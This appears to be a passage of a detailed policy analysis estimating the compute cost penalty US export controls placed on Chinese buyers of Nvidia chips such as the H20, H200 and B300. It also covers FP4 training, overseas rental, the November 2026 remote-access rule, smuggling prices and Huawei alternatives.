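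The timing suggests that Washington politics also mattered. AsiaOne reports that Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned the week before over allegations about his private life, including one involving an alleged Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes increased scrutiny of the company's China business as a result. On the day it announced the halt, Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). BIS had issued a new rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips only days earlier, but Kress did not connect it with the halt.

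In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had already ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export limits. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. Nvidia's forecast for China was zero, so either it did not expect to deliver many of these cards in the next quarter or it doesn't count them as data-centre processors. By early December Nvidia had not announced any resumption of H200 shipments.

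## The compute penalty compared across the chips

Before Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, two groups had published estimates of how far it lagged behind the best American chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap at 3.54 times per chip and 2.57 times per dollar. The Institute for Progress put the extra cost of a training cluster at about 50 percent. The estimates differ mainly because the groups used different number formats for the American chip and assumed different prices.

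### The MIT study

Del Sozzo and colleagues at FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected data on 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They took most of the data from Nvidia's documents and the rest from databases such as TechPowerUp. All speeds are theoretical peaks on dense data. To measure the effect of export rules, they checked each chip's TPP, area and NVLink bandwidth against the limits of 2022 and those in force in 2025. They then divided the highest TPP on sale in the United States by the highest TPP that each set of limits allowed.

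| Best exportable chip | TPP | Gap to the B300 in TPP | Gap in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (limits in force in 2025) | 2,368 | 23.6 times | 5.16 times |
| H200 (after the December 2025 approval) | 15,832 | 3.54 times | 2.57 times |
| H800 (2022 limits) | 15,832 | 3.54 times | |

The study lists the B300 at 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, which gives a TPP of 56,000, slightly more than the 54,000 implied by the institute's figures. According to the study, the 2025 limits held China to a performance level that Nvidia's American chips had passed in 2020, and the H200's approval moved that date to 2024.

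The figure of 3.54 appears twice because the H800 and the H200 have the same computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that the approval brought the gap back to its level under the 2022 rule. But Chinese buyers were not that far behind in 2023, when the rule was in force, because the H800 matched the TPP of the H100, the frontier chip at the time. The study compares a chip from 2023 with one from 2025, which assumes that Nvidia would have designed nothing new for China in between. If the 2022 rule had stayed in place, Nvidia would probably have sold China a Blackwell chip with full speed and slower links, as it had done with the two previous generations, and the gap in TPP would have stayed near zero.

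The per-dollar figures are based on launch prices. The most expensive chip in the data cost $55,000. If that was the B300, the ratios imply prices of about $40,000 for the H200 and $12,000 for the H20.

### From 3.54 times to 50 percent

Four steps connect the two estimates for the H200, and the same steps work for the H20. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the two groups' data.

| How much better the B300 is | than the H200 | than the H20 |
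|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 3.54 times | 23.6 times |
| TPP per dollar, launch prices | 2.57 times | 5.16 times |
| FP8 speed per dollar, launch prices | 1.65 times* | 3.3 times* |
| FP8 speed per dollar, late 2025 prices | 1.24 times* | 3.4 times* |
| Training per dollar, whole cluster | 1.47 times* | 5.9 times* |

Changing the format makes the largest difference for the H200. The B300's TPP would be 36,000 instead of 56,000 if calculated from its FP8 speed.

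At launch, the H200 seems to have cost 73 percent as much as the B300 did about a year later, but by late 2025 an H200 server rented for only 55 percent as much as a B300 server. The rental figures are the better basis for comparison because a buyer choosing between the two in December 2025 faced the later prices, although rents measure purchase prices only indirectly. If an H200 server cost 73 percent as much as a B300 server, the whole-cluster penalty would be 76 percent instead of 47 percent.

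Adding networking and electricity in the last step widens the gap again. The increase is very large for the H20 because it takes 15 H20s to match one B300, and the institute's method gives each H20 its own network connection. An operator could probably let such slow chips share connections, so 5.9 times is an upper estimate.

The estimated benefit of the H200's approval also depends on the measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a foreign buyer could now get twice as much TPP for the same money. Based on the whole-cluster figures, the buyer could get up to four times as much training.

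### How much of the FP4 speed developers can use

The H200's penalty against the B300 would exceed 300 percent only if American developers could train entirely in FP4. By late 2026 FP4 training worked, but with restrictions that removed much of the extra speed.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested several methods of training in Nvidia's FP4 format. The team, which includes Nvidia engineers, trained a dense model with 8 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, each on up to a trillion tokens. With the best method, the final loss (the error in predicting text) was less than 1.2 percent higher than with 16-bit training for the dense model, and less than 0.81 percent higher for the mixture-of-experts model. To achieve this, the team had to keep the last 15 percent of the layers in 16-bit arithmetic. When it used FP4 throughout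 the dense model, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens.

Those 16-bit layers limit the gain severely. Take the time a B300 needs to train a model in FP8 as 1, and suppose that every layer takes equally long. FP4 is three times as fast as FP8 on this chip, and 16-bit arithmetic is half as fast. The time with the mixed method is then:

0.85 ÷ 3 + 0.15 × 2 ≈ 0.58

The B300 would therefore train at most 1.7 times as fast as in FP8, and an H200 cluster would cost about 150 percent more than an equally fast B300 cluster. These figures are still a best case for the B300 because they leave out everything FP4 does not speed up, such as communication between chips.

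One real training run gained far less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights, trained in FP4 on 4.5 trillion tokens, without exempting the first or last layers, before its developers switched to 16 bits for the final quarter of the run. FP4 made training about 20 percent faster than 16-bit arithmetic. Blackwell's peak speed in FP4 is four to six times its 16-bit speed, so FP4 can have fully accelerated only the operations that took up about a fifth of the 16-bit training time. Larger models spend more of their time multiplying matrices and should gain more. But these gains are measured against 16-bit arithmetic, which an H200 can also beat by using FP8.

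Developers also have reason to be careful with FP4 in expensive runs. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker ones looked better at first. They write that there is "still no definitive solution". Leading companies seldom disclose how they train, so some may have made more progress with FP4. On the published evidence, the FP8 comparison was still the better guide to training costs in late 2026, and the penalty against the B300 is plausibly between 50 and 150 percent.

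FP4 may not remain an American advantage either. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports training with a 4-bit format on Huawei's chips. At least 75 percent of the work ran in FP4, and the results stayed within about 1 percent of a full-precision baseline.

For inference, FP4 matters mostly in prefill, because an H200 can also store weights in 4 bits for decode. To benefit in prefill, a model has to do its arithmetic in FP4. The Institute for Progress found that models that mix formats, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, could not use Blackwell's FP4 circuits, but it expected the benefit to grow in some cases.

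### The chips side by side

The table compares each chip with the frontier chip at the time of its introduction by Nvidia or, for the B30A and H200, at the time Washington ruled on it. Speeds and bandwidths are shares of the frontier chip's. The penalties are for whole clusters, and the decode figures assume only memory bandwidth limits speed. An asterisk marks a price or penalty calculated from published specifications and prices.

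| | A800 | H800 | H20 | B30A | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2022 | March 2023 | Early 2024 | November 2025 (refused) | December 2025 (approved) |
| Frontier chip | H100 | H100 | H100 | B300 | B300 |
| Computing speed | 32% | 100% | 15% | 50% | 44% |
| Memory bandwidth | 60% | 100% | 119% | 50% | 60% |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 44% | 44% | 100% | | 50% |
| Price | $12,400 (2023) | | $12,000 (2025) | $22,500 (2025, reported) | $30,000* (2025) |
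| Frontier chip's price | about $40,000 | | $30,000–34,000* (2025) | $53,000 (2025) | $53,000 (2025) |
| Penalty, training | 48%* | 0–40%* | 231–255%* | about 20% | about 50% |
| Penalty, decode | −22%* | about 0%* | −56% to −58%* | 24%* | 8%* |

Computing speeds are for FP8 arithmetic, except in the A800's column, where they are for 16-bit numbers because that chip has no FP8 arithmetic. The H800's penalties are calculated on the assumption that it cost the same as an H100, since no reliable price survives from the months when it was on sale.

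The H20's training penalty is several times that of any other chip in the table, and no plausible error in the prices would change that. The order of the other four chips is much less certain. The A800 and the H200 have almost equal penalties, but the A800's figure is based on retail prices from a time of shortage. If an H100 had cost $30,000 instead of $40,000, the A800's penalty would have been 71 percent.

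The order is nearly reversed for decode. Relative to the frontier chip, the H20 was the cheapest of the five and the B30A would have been the most expensive, although the B30A was among the best for training. A buyer would have needed two B30As to match each B300 on any workload, whereas the H20 lost only arithmetic speed.

The decode figures are best cases for the older or slower chip. StepFun put the H20's penalty at about 140 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The H200's 8 percent is also optimistic. The Institute for Progress cites Nvidia benchmarks of two models that cannot use Blackwell's FP4 circuits, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. Blackwell ran them four to five times as fast as the H200, although the B300's memory bandwidth is only 1.67 times as high. The institute argues that the H200's lower price cancels most of this advantage, but at the rental prices in its own data, Blackwell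 would still produce 2.2 to 2.7 times as much output per dollar. The higher figure implies a penalty of 170 percent. Nvidia had an interest in making its new chip look good, so the true penalty for such models probably lies between 8 and 170 percent.

### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

Every penalty in the table applies to one date. An unchanged chip falls further behind each time Nvidia releases a better one in the United States, even if the export rules don't change.

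Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates give a rough idea of the speed of this process. Across all the chips in their data, 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 41 percent a year. Among the best chips of each year, memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only 5.6 percent. If a permitted chip keeps its price while American chips improve at a yearly rate *g*, then after *t* years:

penalty = (1 + starting penalty) × (1 + *g*)^*t* − 1

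| Years after a starting penalty of zero | Training | Decode limited by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 6% |
| 2 | 99% | 12% |
| 3 | 180% | 18% |

A limit on computing speed therefore tightens quickly for training but slowly for decode. In an open market, old chips also get cheaper, which slows the growth of the penalty. Scarcity can keep prices from falling, as it did for the H200 in China in 2026.

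The frontier moved again in the second half of 2026, when Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin. The new systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second and 17,500 trillion in FP8, both on dense data. Both speeds give a TPP of 140,000. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion for inference, but that figure depends on skipping zeros and doesn't count towards TPP. Memory bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, less than the 22 TB/s reported in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

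| Frontier chip | FP8 speed relative to the H20 | FP8 speed relative to the H200 | Memory bandwidth relative to the H20 | Memory bandwidth relative to the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6.7 times | 1.0 times | 0.8 times | 0.7 times |
| B300 | 15 times | 2.3 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Rubin | 59 times | 8.8 times | 4.8 times | 4.0 times |

By the MIT study's measure, the H200's gap grew from 3.54 to 8.8 times within a year of its approval, and the H20's grew from 23.6 to 59 times. The frontier moved even faster for developers who train in FP8. Rubin has 2.5 times the B300's TPP but 3.9 times its FP8 speed, because the B300's unusually high FP4 speed inflated its TPP.

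Calculating penalties from these ratios requires a price for Rubin, and no reliable figure is available. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year. The following table uses three invented prices, with the H200 at $30,000 and the H20 at $12,000. It includes only the cost of the chips.

| Assumed price of a Rubin GPU | $60,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
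|---|---|---|---|
| H200, training in FP8 | 342% | 232% | 165% |
| H200, decode limited by memory bandwidth | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| H20, training in FP8 | 1,082% | 787% | 609% |
| H20, decode limited by memory bandwidth | −4% | −28% | −42% |

On chip prices alone, the H200's training penalty against the B300 was 29 percent. For the H200's penalty against Rubin to stay at 29 percent, Rubin would have to cost about $206,000, nearly four times as much as the B300. But almost three years after it went on sale, the H20 would still be cheaper than Rubin for memory-limited decode if Rubin cost more than about $58,000. The older chips again compare less well on large mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia projects that Rubin will generate text with one such model at a tenth of the GB200's cost, though this is the seller's forecast for a job that suits its new system.

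The chips can be compared by electricity use, which does not depend on prices. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which together do 700 quintillion FP8 operations per second. Matching that speed would take about 354,000 H200s, whose servers alone would draw about 450 megawatts by the institute's figure for maximum power. Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit at most 200,000 H200s.

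Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, so these figures apply to companies that already have the chip, or to new buyers if sales resume. A different chip would not help much under the current rules, because the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The B300's TPP was 2.7 times that limit when BIS published the rule, and Rubin's is 6.7 times the limit.

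Chinese chips could eventually stop the penalty from growing, since a buyer who can get better value from Huawei does not need an ageing Nvidia chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap created by export controls will last. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. McGuire expects the gap to widen over the next few years. He calculates from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best in late 2025 and will have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 even had a lower TPP than its existing Ascend 910C. Both views could be right, because the British restrictions took decades to fail, but a similar delay would be too long for a company that has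 to train a model in 2027.

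## What made the penalty rise or fall

A limit on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs only when it cut something they needed and Nvidia did not make up for the cut with a lower price. By 2026 those costs also depended heavily on how much computing the companies could rent abroad and how many chips Beijing let them import.

### What the rules measured and what buyers needed

The 2022 rule let Nvidia choose between reducing a chip's processing speed and slowing its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, which added little to most buyers' costs. The 2023 rule limited processing speed, which training depends on, but not memory bandwidth, which became more valuable when reasoning models arrived a year later. In April 2025 Washington limited memory bandwidth too, and the first chip Nvidia built under that limit, the RTX Pro 6000D, was poor value for running large models. Triolo,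 a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that fixed technical limits soon become outdated in an industry that changes this fast.

Nvidia's prices affected the penalty as much as its engineering did. The table shows the training penalty calculated from chip prices alone, first assuming each chip cost as much as the frontier chip of its time, then using its own price. It leaves out the H800 because there is no reliable price for it.

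| | At the frontier chip's price | At its own price |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 217% | −2% |
| H20 | 568% | 134–167% |
| B30A | 100% | −15% |
| H200 | 127% | 29% |

For every chip except the H20, the lower price removed most or all of the gap, and the remaining penalty came largely from networking. The H20 was bad value for training because it cost more than a third as much as an H100 but had less than a sixth of its speed. Nvidia could charge that much because the H20 was still cheap for many kinds of decode, which kept up demand.

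### How long each chip stayed on sale

BIS took 12 months to close the gap in its 2022 rule, although officials had understood the problem after two months. It took another 18 months to restrict the H20. Nvidia did not publish unit sales, so the numbers below are rough estimates based on revenue and typical prices.

| | Sold to China | Length | Who ended or blocked sales | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
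| A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 11 months | Washington | At most 300,000 to 730,000, including H800s |
| H800 | March to October 2023 | 7 months | Washington | Included above |
| H20, no licence needed | Early 2024 to April 2025 | about 14 months | Washington | 1.4 million |
| H20, licensed | From August 2025 | | Beijing | 5,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | September 2025 | Days, for large companies | Beijing | Unknown |
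| H200 | July to November 2026 | 4 months | Nvidia, after Beijing had limited imports | 80,000 |

The figure for the A800 and H800 is an upper limit because it is based on the assumption that all of Nvidia's $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023 came from these chips, at $12,400 for an A800 or $30,000 for an H800. The H20 estimate is the million chips Nvidia made in 2024 plus those it sold for $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025.

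The two delays let China import different kinds of computing capacity. On these estimates, the A800s and H800s together had at most the computing speed of 230,000 to 300,000 H100s. The H20s had less, about 210,000, even though there were far more of them. But they had the memory bandwidth of about 1.6 million H100s, roughly four times the maximum for the earlier chips. The slow response to the H20 therefore mattered mainly for inference and for the parts of training that consist of decode.

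Buyers also respond to rules they expect. Gupta and colleagues observed in 2024 that Chinese companies stockpiled chips whenever they saw restrictions coming, and predicted that they would do the same with the H20, which they did the following spring. A long public debate before a rule can therefore undo part of its effect.

### When Beijing refused

The penalty rose when Washington refused to allow the export of a chip, because Chinese companies had to use a worse one. Beijing's refusals left the nominal penalty unchanged but reduced the number of chips that companies could buy at that price.

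In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cite researchers who estimated that the January 2026 rule would allow China just under a million H200s. Actual sales were about 8 percent of that. Tang and Tran also cite reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30. They expected China to use the H200 temporarily, until its own industry could produce more chips.

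Because the H200 was scarce and its unofficial price was far above the American price, companies turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that both governments seemed likely to tolerate. Chinese orders for it passed 6 million, at about $11,400 each for the largest buyers, who want it mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the same companies had shown little interest in the similar RTX Pro 6000D because they hoped Washington would allow something better.

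Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 5500 as a workstation card, perhaps to qualify for the 2023 rule's exemption for chips not meant for data centres. But Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of their orders, and commercial deliveries will not start until early 2027.

### Renting frontier chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country even if US export controls barred it from buying them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export.

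Several large companies used this route. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through the British cloud company Nscale. Those chips train in FP8 about as fast as 4,500 H800s, more than twice the number DeepSeek used for V3. The subsidiary accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

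EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes further deals with Chinese companies, including Tencent's plan to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each GB300 is as fast as a B300, these chips would provide more total computing power than the roughly 10,000 H200s that Tencent received in August.

A company that rents the frontier chip at the market price pays no compute penalty, but that price has risen for everyone. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from Liquid Compute, a New York startup that tracks the market. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November.

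For the largest Chinese companies, training costs never depended entirely on the chips on sale in China. Those chips mattered more to companies without foreign subsidiaries and for work that had to stay in the country.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this route. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text.

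The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The same applies to companies based in, or with a parent in, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. The bureau reviews applications case by case. The rule does not change the limits on chips sold to China.

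According to Morrison Foerster, a significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all data centres that operators have linked to work as one. This threshold equals about 220 B300s, 760 H200s or 85 Rubin GPUs. Judging by FP8 speeds, 220 B300s would take about seven months to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

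| Part of the rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Licence to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements | From 19 November 2026 |
| Grace period for qualifying shipments already under way | 30 days |
| Deadline for public comments | 19 January 2027 |
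| Deadline for data centres that already serve such customers to get a licence | 17 February 2027 |

The rule covers data centres "wherever located", although some news reports describe it as covering only those in the five countries. It therefore applies to ByteDance's chips in Norway, whose combined TPP is about six times the threshold. ByteDance may keep some of its capacity because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A data centre that misses the February deadline can keep operating but faces "future export restrictions", so it could lose access to new American chips. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

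The rule could raise Chinese companies' costs even if the chips sold in China don't change. Suppose a company rents half its computing abroad at the American price and does the rest at home at a 200 percent penalty. Its average penalty is 100 percent. If it loses the foreign half and has to replace it at home, the average rises to 200 percent.

The rule may also make computing cheaper for American companies. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres were trying to sell buyers in the United States capacity meant for Chinese customers. The 7 percent fall in rents fits this account, although some of the fall may have come before the rule. Delivery times of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300s also do not suggest a glut.

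How much the rule raises costs will depend on the licences BIS grants and on how easily companies can divide their work. Tang and Tran warned in February 2026 that customers can get around such thresholds by spreading work over many small rentals. A company could rent 2,000 B300s by taking 200 from each of ten unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much better for answering users, because each server can handle its own conversations. The rule is therefore likely to raise the penalty for training more than for inference.

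### Smuggled chips

Tang and Tran also expected tighter limits on renting to push some demand towards smuggled hardware. Prices for smuggled B300 servers, which hold eight chips each, had been rising long before the rule. The table combines figures from The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026) and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The last column uses the Institute for Progress's method for whole clusters, with an American price of $550,000 per server and equal networking and energy costs.

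| | Price in China | In dollars | Penalty for a whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $570,000 | 3% |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan | $0.8–1.0 million | 30–60% |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 210% |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 250% |
| Late November 2026 | | up to $3.4 million | up to 370% |

In late 2025, when Washington was deciding whether to allow H200 sales to China, a smuggled B300 server cost barely more than one bought legally in the United States. For a company willing to break the law, training on smuggled B300s was cheaper than training on H200s would have been, but a year later it was one of the most expensive options.

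The Next Web says the rise up to April came from strong demand, tighter enforcement and the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker. In June, a US crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at Chinese customs restricted supply at the same time. Prices for servers with five-year-old A100s tripled to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

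The quoted prices may overstate what buyers pay. Caijing followed a middleman who went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposed to be staying. He found 40 or 50 other middlemen there but no owner. After two months, he had not closed a deal.

At $3.4 million, a server costs as much as renting eight B300s at the international price for nearly seven years, up from less than two years in late 2025. Anyone who actually pays the November price must be unable to rent abroad or have a strong reason to keep the work in China, so foreign rental was not a full substitute even before BIS restricted it.

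Smuggled servers are also worth less than legal ones. Nvidia refuses to service or support them, and many Chinese technology companies avoid having them on their books for fear of US sanctions, as The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are poor. The $1 billion reported in Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) would buy about 19,000 B300s at American prices. The Information has since linked Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Huang is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre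 linked to her.

*DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the chips were first installed in data centres outside China, where they stayed until the sites passed inspection. According to these sources, workers then took the servers apart and shipped the chips to China, where DeepSeek used them to develop a new model.

### Huawei's chips

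Huawei is the main alternative for buyers who want to stay within both countries' laws. With the late 2025 prices and whole-cluster method used by the Institute for Progress, training on Huawei's Ascend 910C would cost roughly 80 percent more than training on B300s. At the lower speed that DeepSeek found in practice, the penalty rises to about 125 percent. Both estimates assume that a 910C uses as much power as an H200 and can train at its full 8-bit speed, so the true penalty is probably higher.

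The penalty on Huawei's chips is still far lower than on a smuggled B300 in late 2026, or on an H200 at the unofficial price. Huawei's chips look so competitive mainly because Nvidia's became scarce, but Huawei's are scarce too. The institute expected Chinese companies to make 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026, although it cited a forecast that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, would raise production 2.75-fold during the year. Huawei's published plans include no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

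Triolo is more optimistic about the Chinese industry. He points to strong local demand, government money and newer chip makers such as Moore Threads and Biren, but he gives no production figures. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026, which is close to the institute's estimate.

### Have the limits worked?

Gupta and colleagues call the attempt to control chips by performance limits "whack-a-mole" and argue that better software can overcome any such limit. Nvidia's first redesigns support this argument, but the later chips weaken it, because Nvidia found no way to offer more training speed under the 2023 rule and offered more memory bandwidth instead. Better software also helps the owners of faster chips, so it did not remove the cost difference.

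The paper's discussion of other ways to get computing is better supported. It cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies iFlytek and SenseTime, both under US sanctions, rented A100s through a cloud company. Limits on the chips sold to China could not have prevented that.

Other analysts think the controls worked once they limited the right thing. Market prices are good evidence for this view. There was almost no large-scale smuggling while the H800 was legal, and by late 2026 sellers were asking six times the American price for a B300 server. Buyers would not consider such prices if they had a good legal substitute.

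Triolo objects that supporters cannot show what the controls achieved, and that Chinese companies keep releasing advanced models. "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" he asks. This is a fair challenge to claims about China's capabilities, but it does not refute the evidence on cost, because a company can pay three times as much for computing and still produce a good model, particularly if it rents some of its chips abroad.

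A harder problem for the supporters is that the right thing to measure changes. The measure used in the 2023 rule worked well only until reasoning models arrived.

The Institute for Progress puts more weight on the total amount of computing a country has. It argues that the performance of a single chip has little strategic importance when buyers can connect more of them. But for a company with a fixed budget, the penalty determines the quantity:

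computing bought = budget ÷ (American price × (1 + penalty))

A penalty of 50 percent leaves the company with two thirds of the computing an American competitor would get for the same money, and a penalty of 250 percent leaves it with 29 percent. The institute relied on this relationship between cost and quantity when it assumed that China would get 70 percent as much computing from H200s as from Blackwell chips. A shortage of chips also raises their price, as it did for the H200 in 2026.

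The total number of chips in a country limits how many users its companies can serve and how large a model they can train. It is less useful for predicting whether one company can build a good model, since 2,048 H800s were enough to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Proposals for better limits

Triolo proposes a limit that rises as the best American chips improve, with regular reviews and a standing panel of industry experts. This would keep the limit from gradually turning into a ban, as a fixed one could. It would also give chip makers and buyers clearer rules than the sudden notices of 2022, 2023 and 2025.

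Such a scale would move quickly, as the January 2026 limits show. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set the TPP limit for case-by-case review at 21,000, or 39 percent of the B300's TPP. The same share of Rubin's TPP is about 54,000, roughly the B300's full TPP. Washington would have come close to reviewing sales of the whole chip to China within about a year of refusing to allow sales of half a B300. Triolo would accept this, since he suggests counting only Rubin or its successors as cutting-edge.

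A scale based on each chip's performance would also not keep the penalty at a set level. A chip equal to half a B300, sold at half the price, raises the cost of training by only about 20 percent, while the H20's penalty was more than ten times that. A scale based on performance per dollar would target the penalty directly, but Nvidia does not publish its prices and could change them at any time.

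Annual reviews would have shortened one of the two delays. BIS would have restricted the H20 about six months earlier, but the A800 and H800 no sooner than it did. Triolo also wants enforcement agencies to stop pursuing smuggled A100s and H200s, which he considers outdated, though Chinese buyers still seem to value both, judging by 2026 prices.

A rule can also limit several properties at once. In these cases, how the rule combined the limits mattered more than how many properties it covered. The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so a designer could comply by reducing one property. The April 2025 notice and the January 2026 rule treat a chip as too powerful if it exceeds any one limit, so a designer has to keep every limited property within its limit. This is why the RTX Pro 6000D had slow memory and no NVLink.

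Limits of this kind can still allow smaller chips such as the B30A, which exceeded the January 2026 limits only in its FP4 speed. BIS prevented this by also requiring a record of American sales.

Dividing a chip into smaller ones doesn't get around the same rule's cap on total exports either, because the cap counts combined TPP, which stays the same. The cap is also the only one of these measures that directly limits quantity, but Beijing let in so few H200s that the cap has probably never limited sales.
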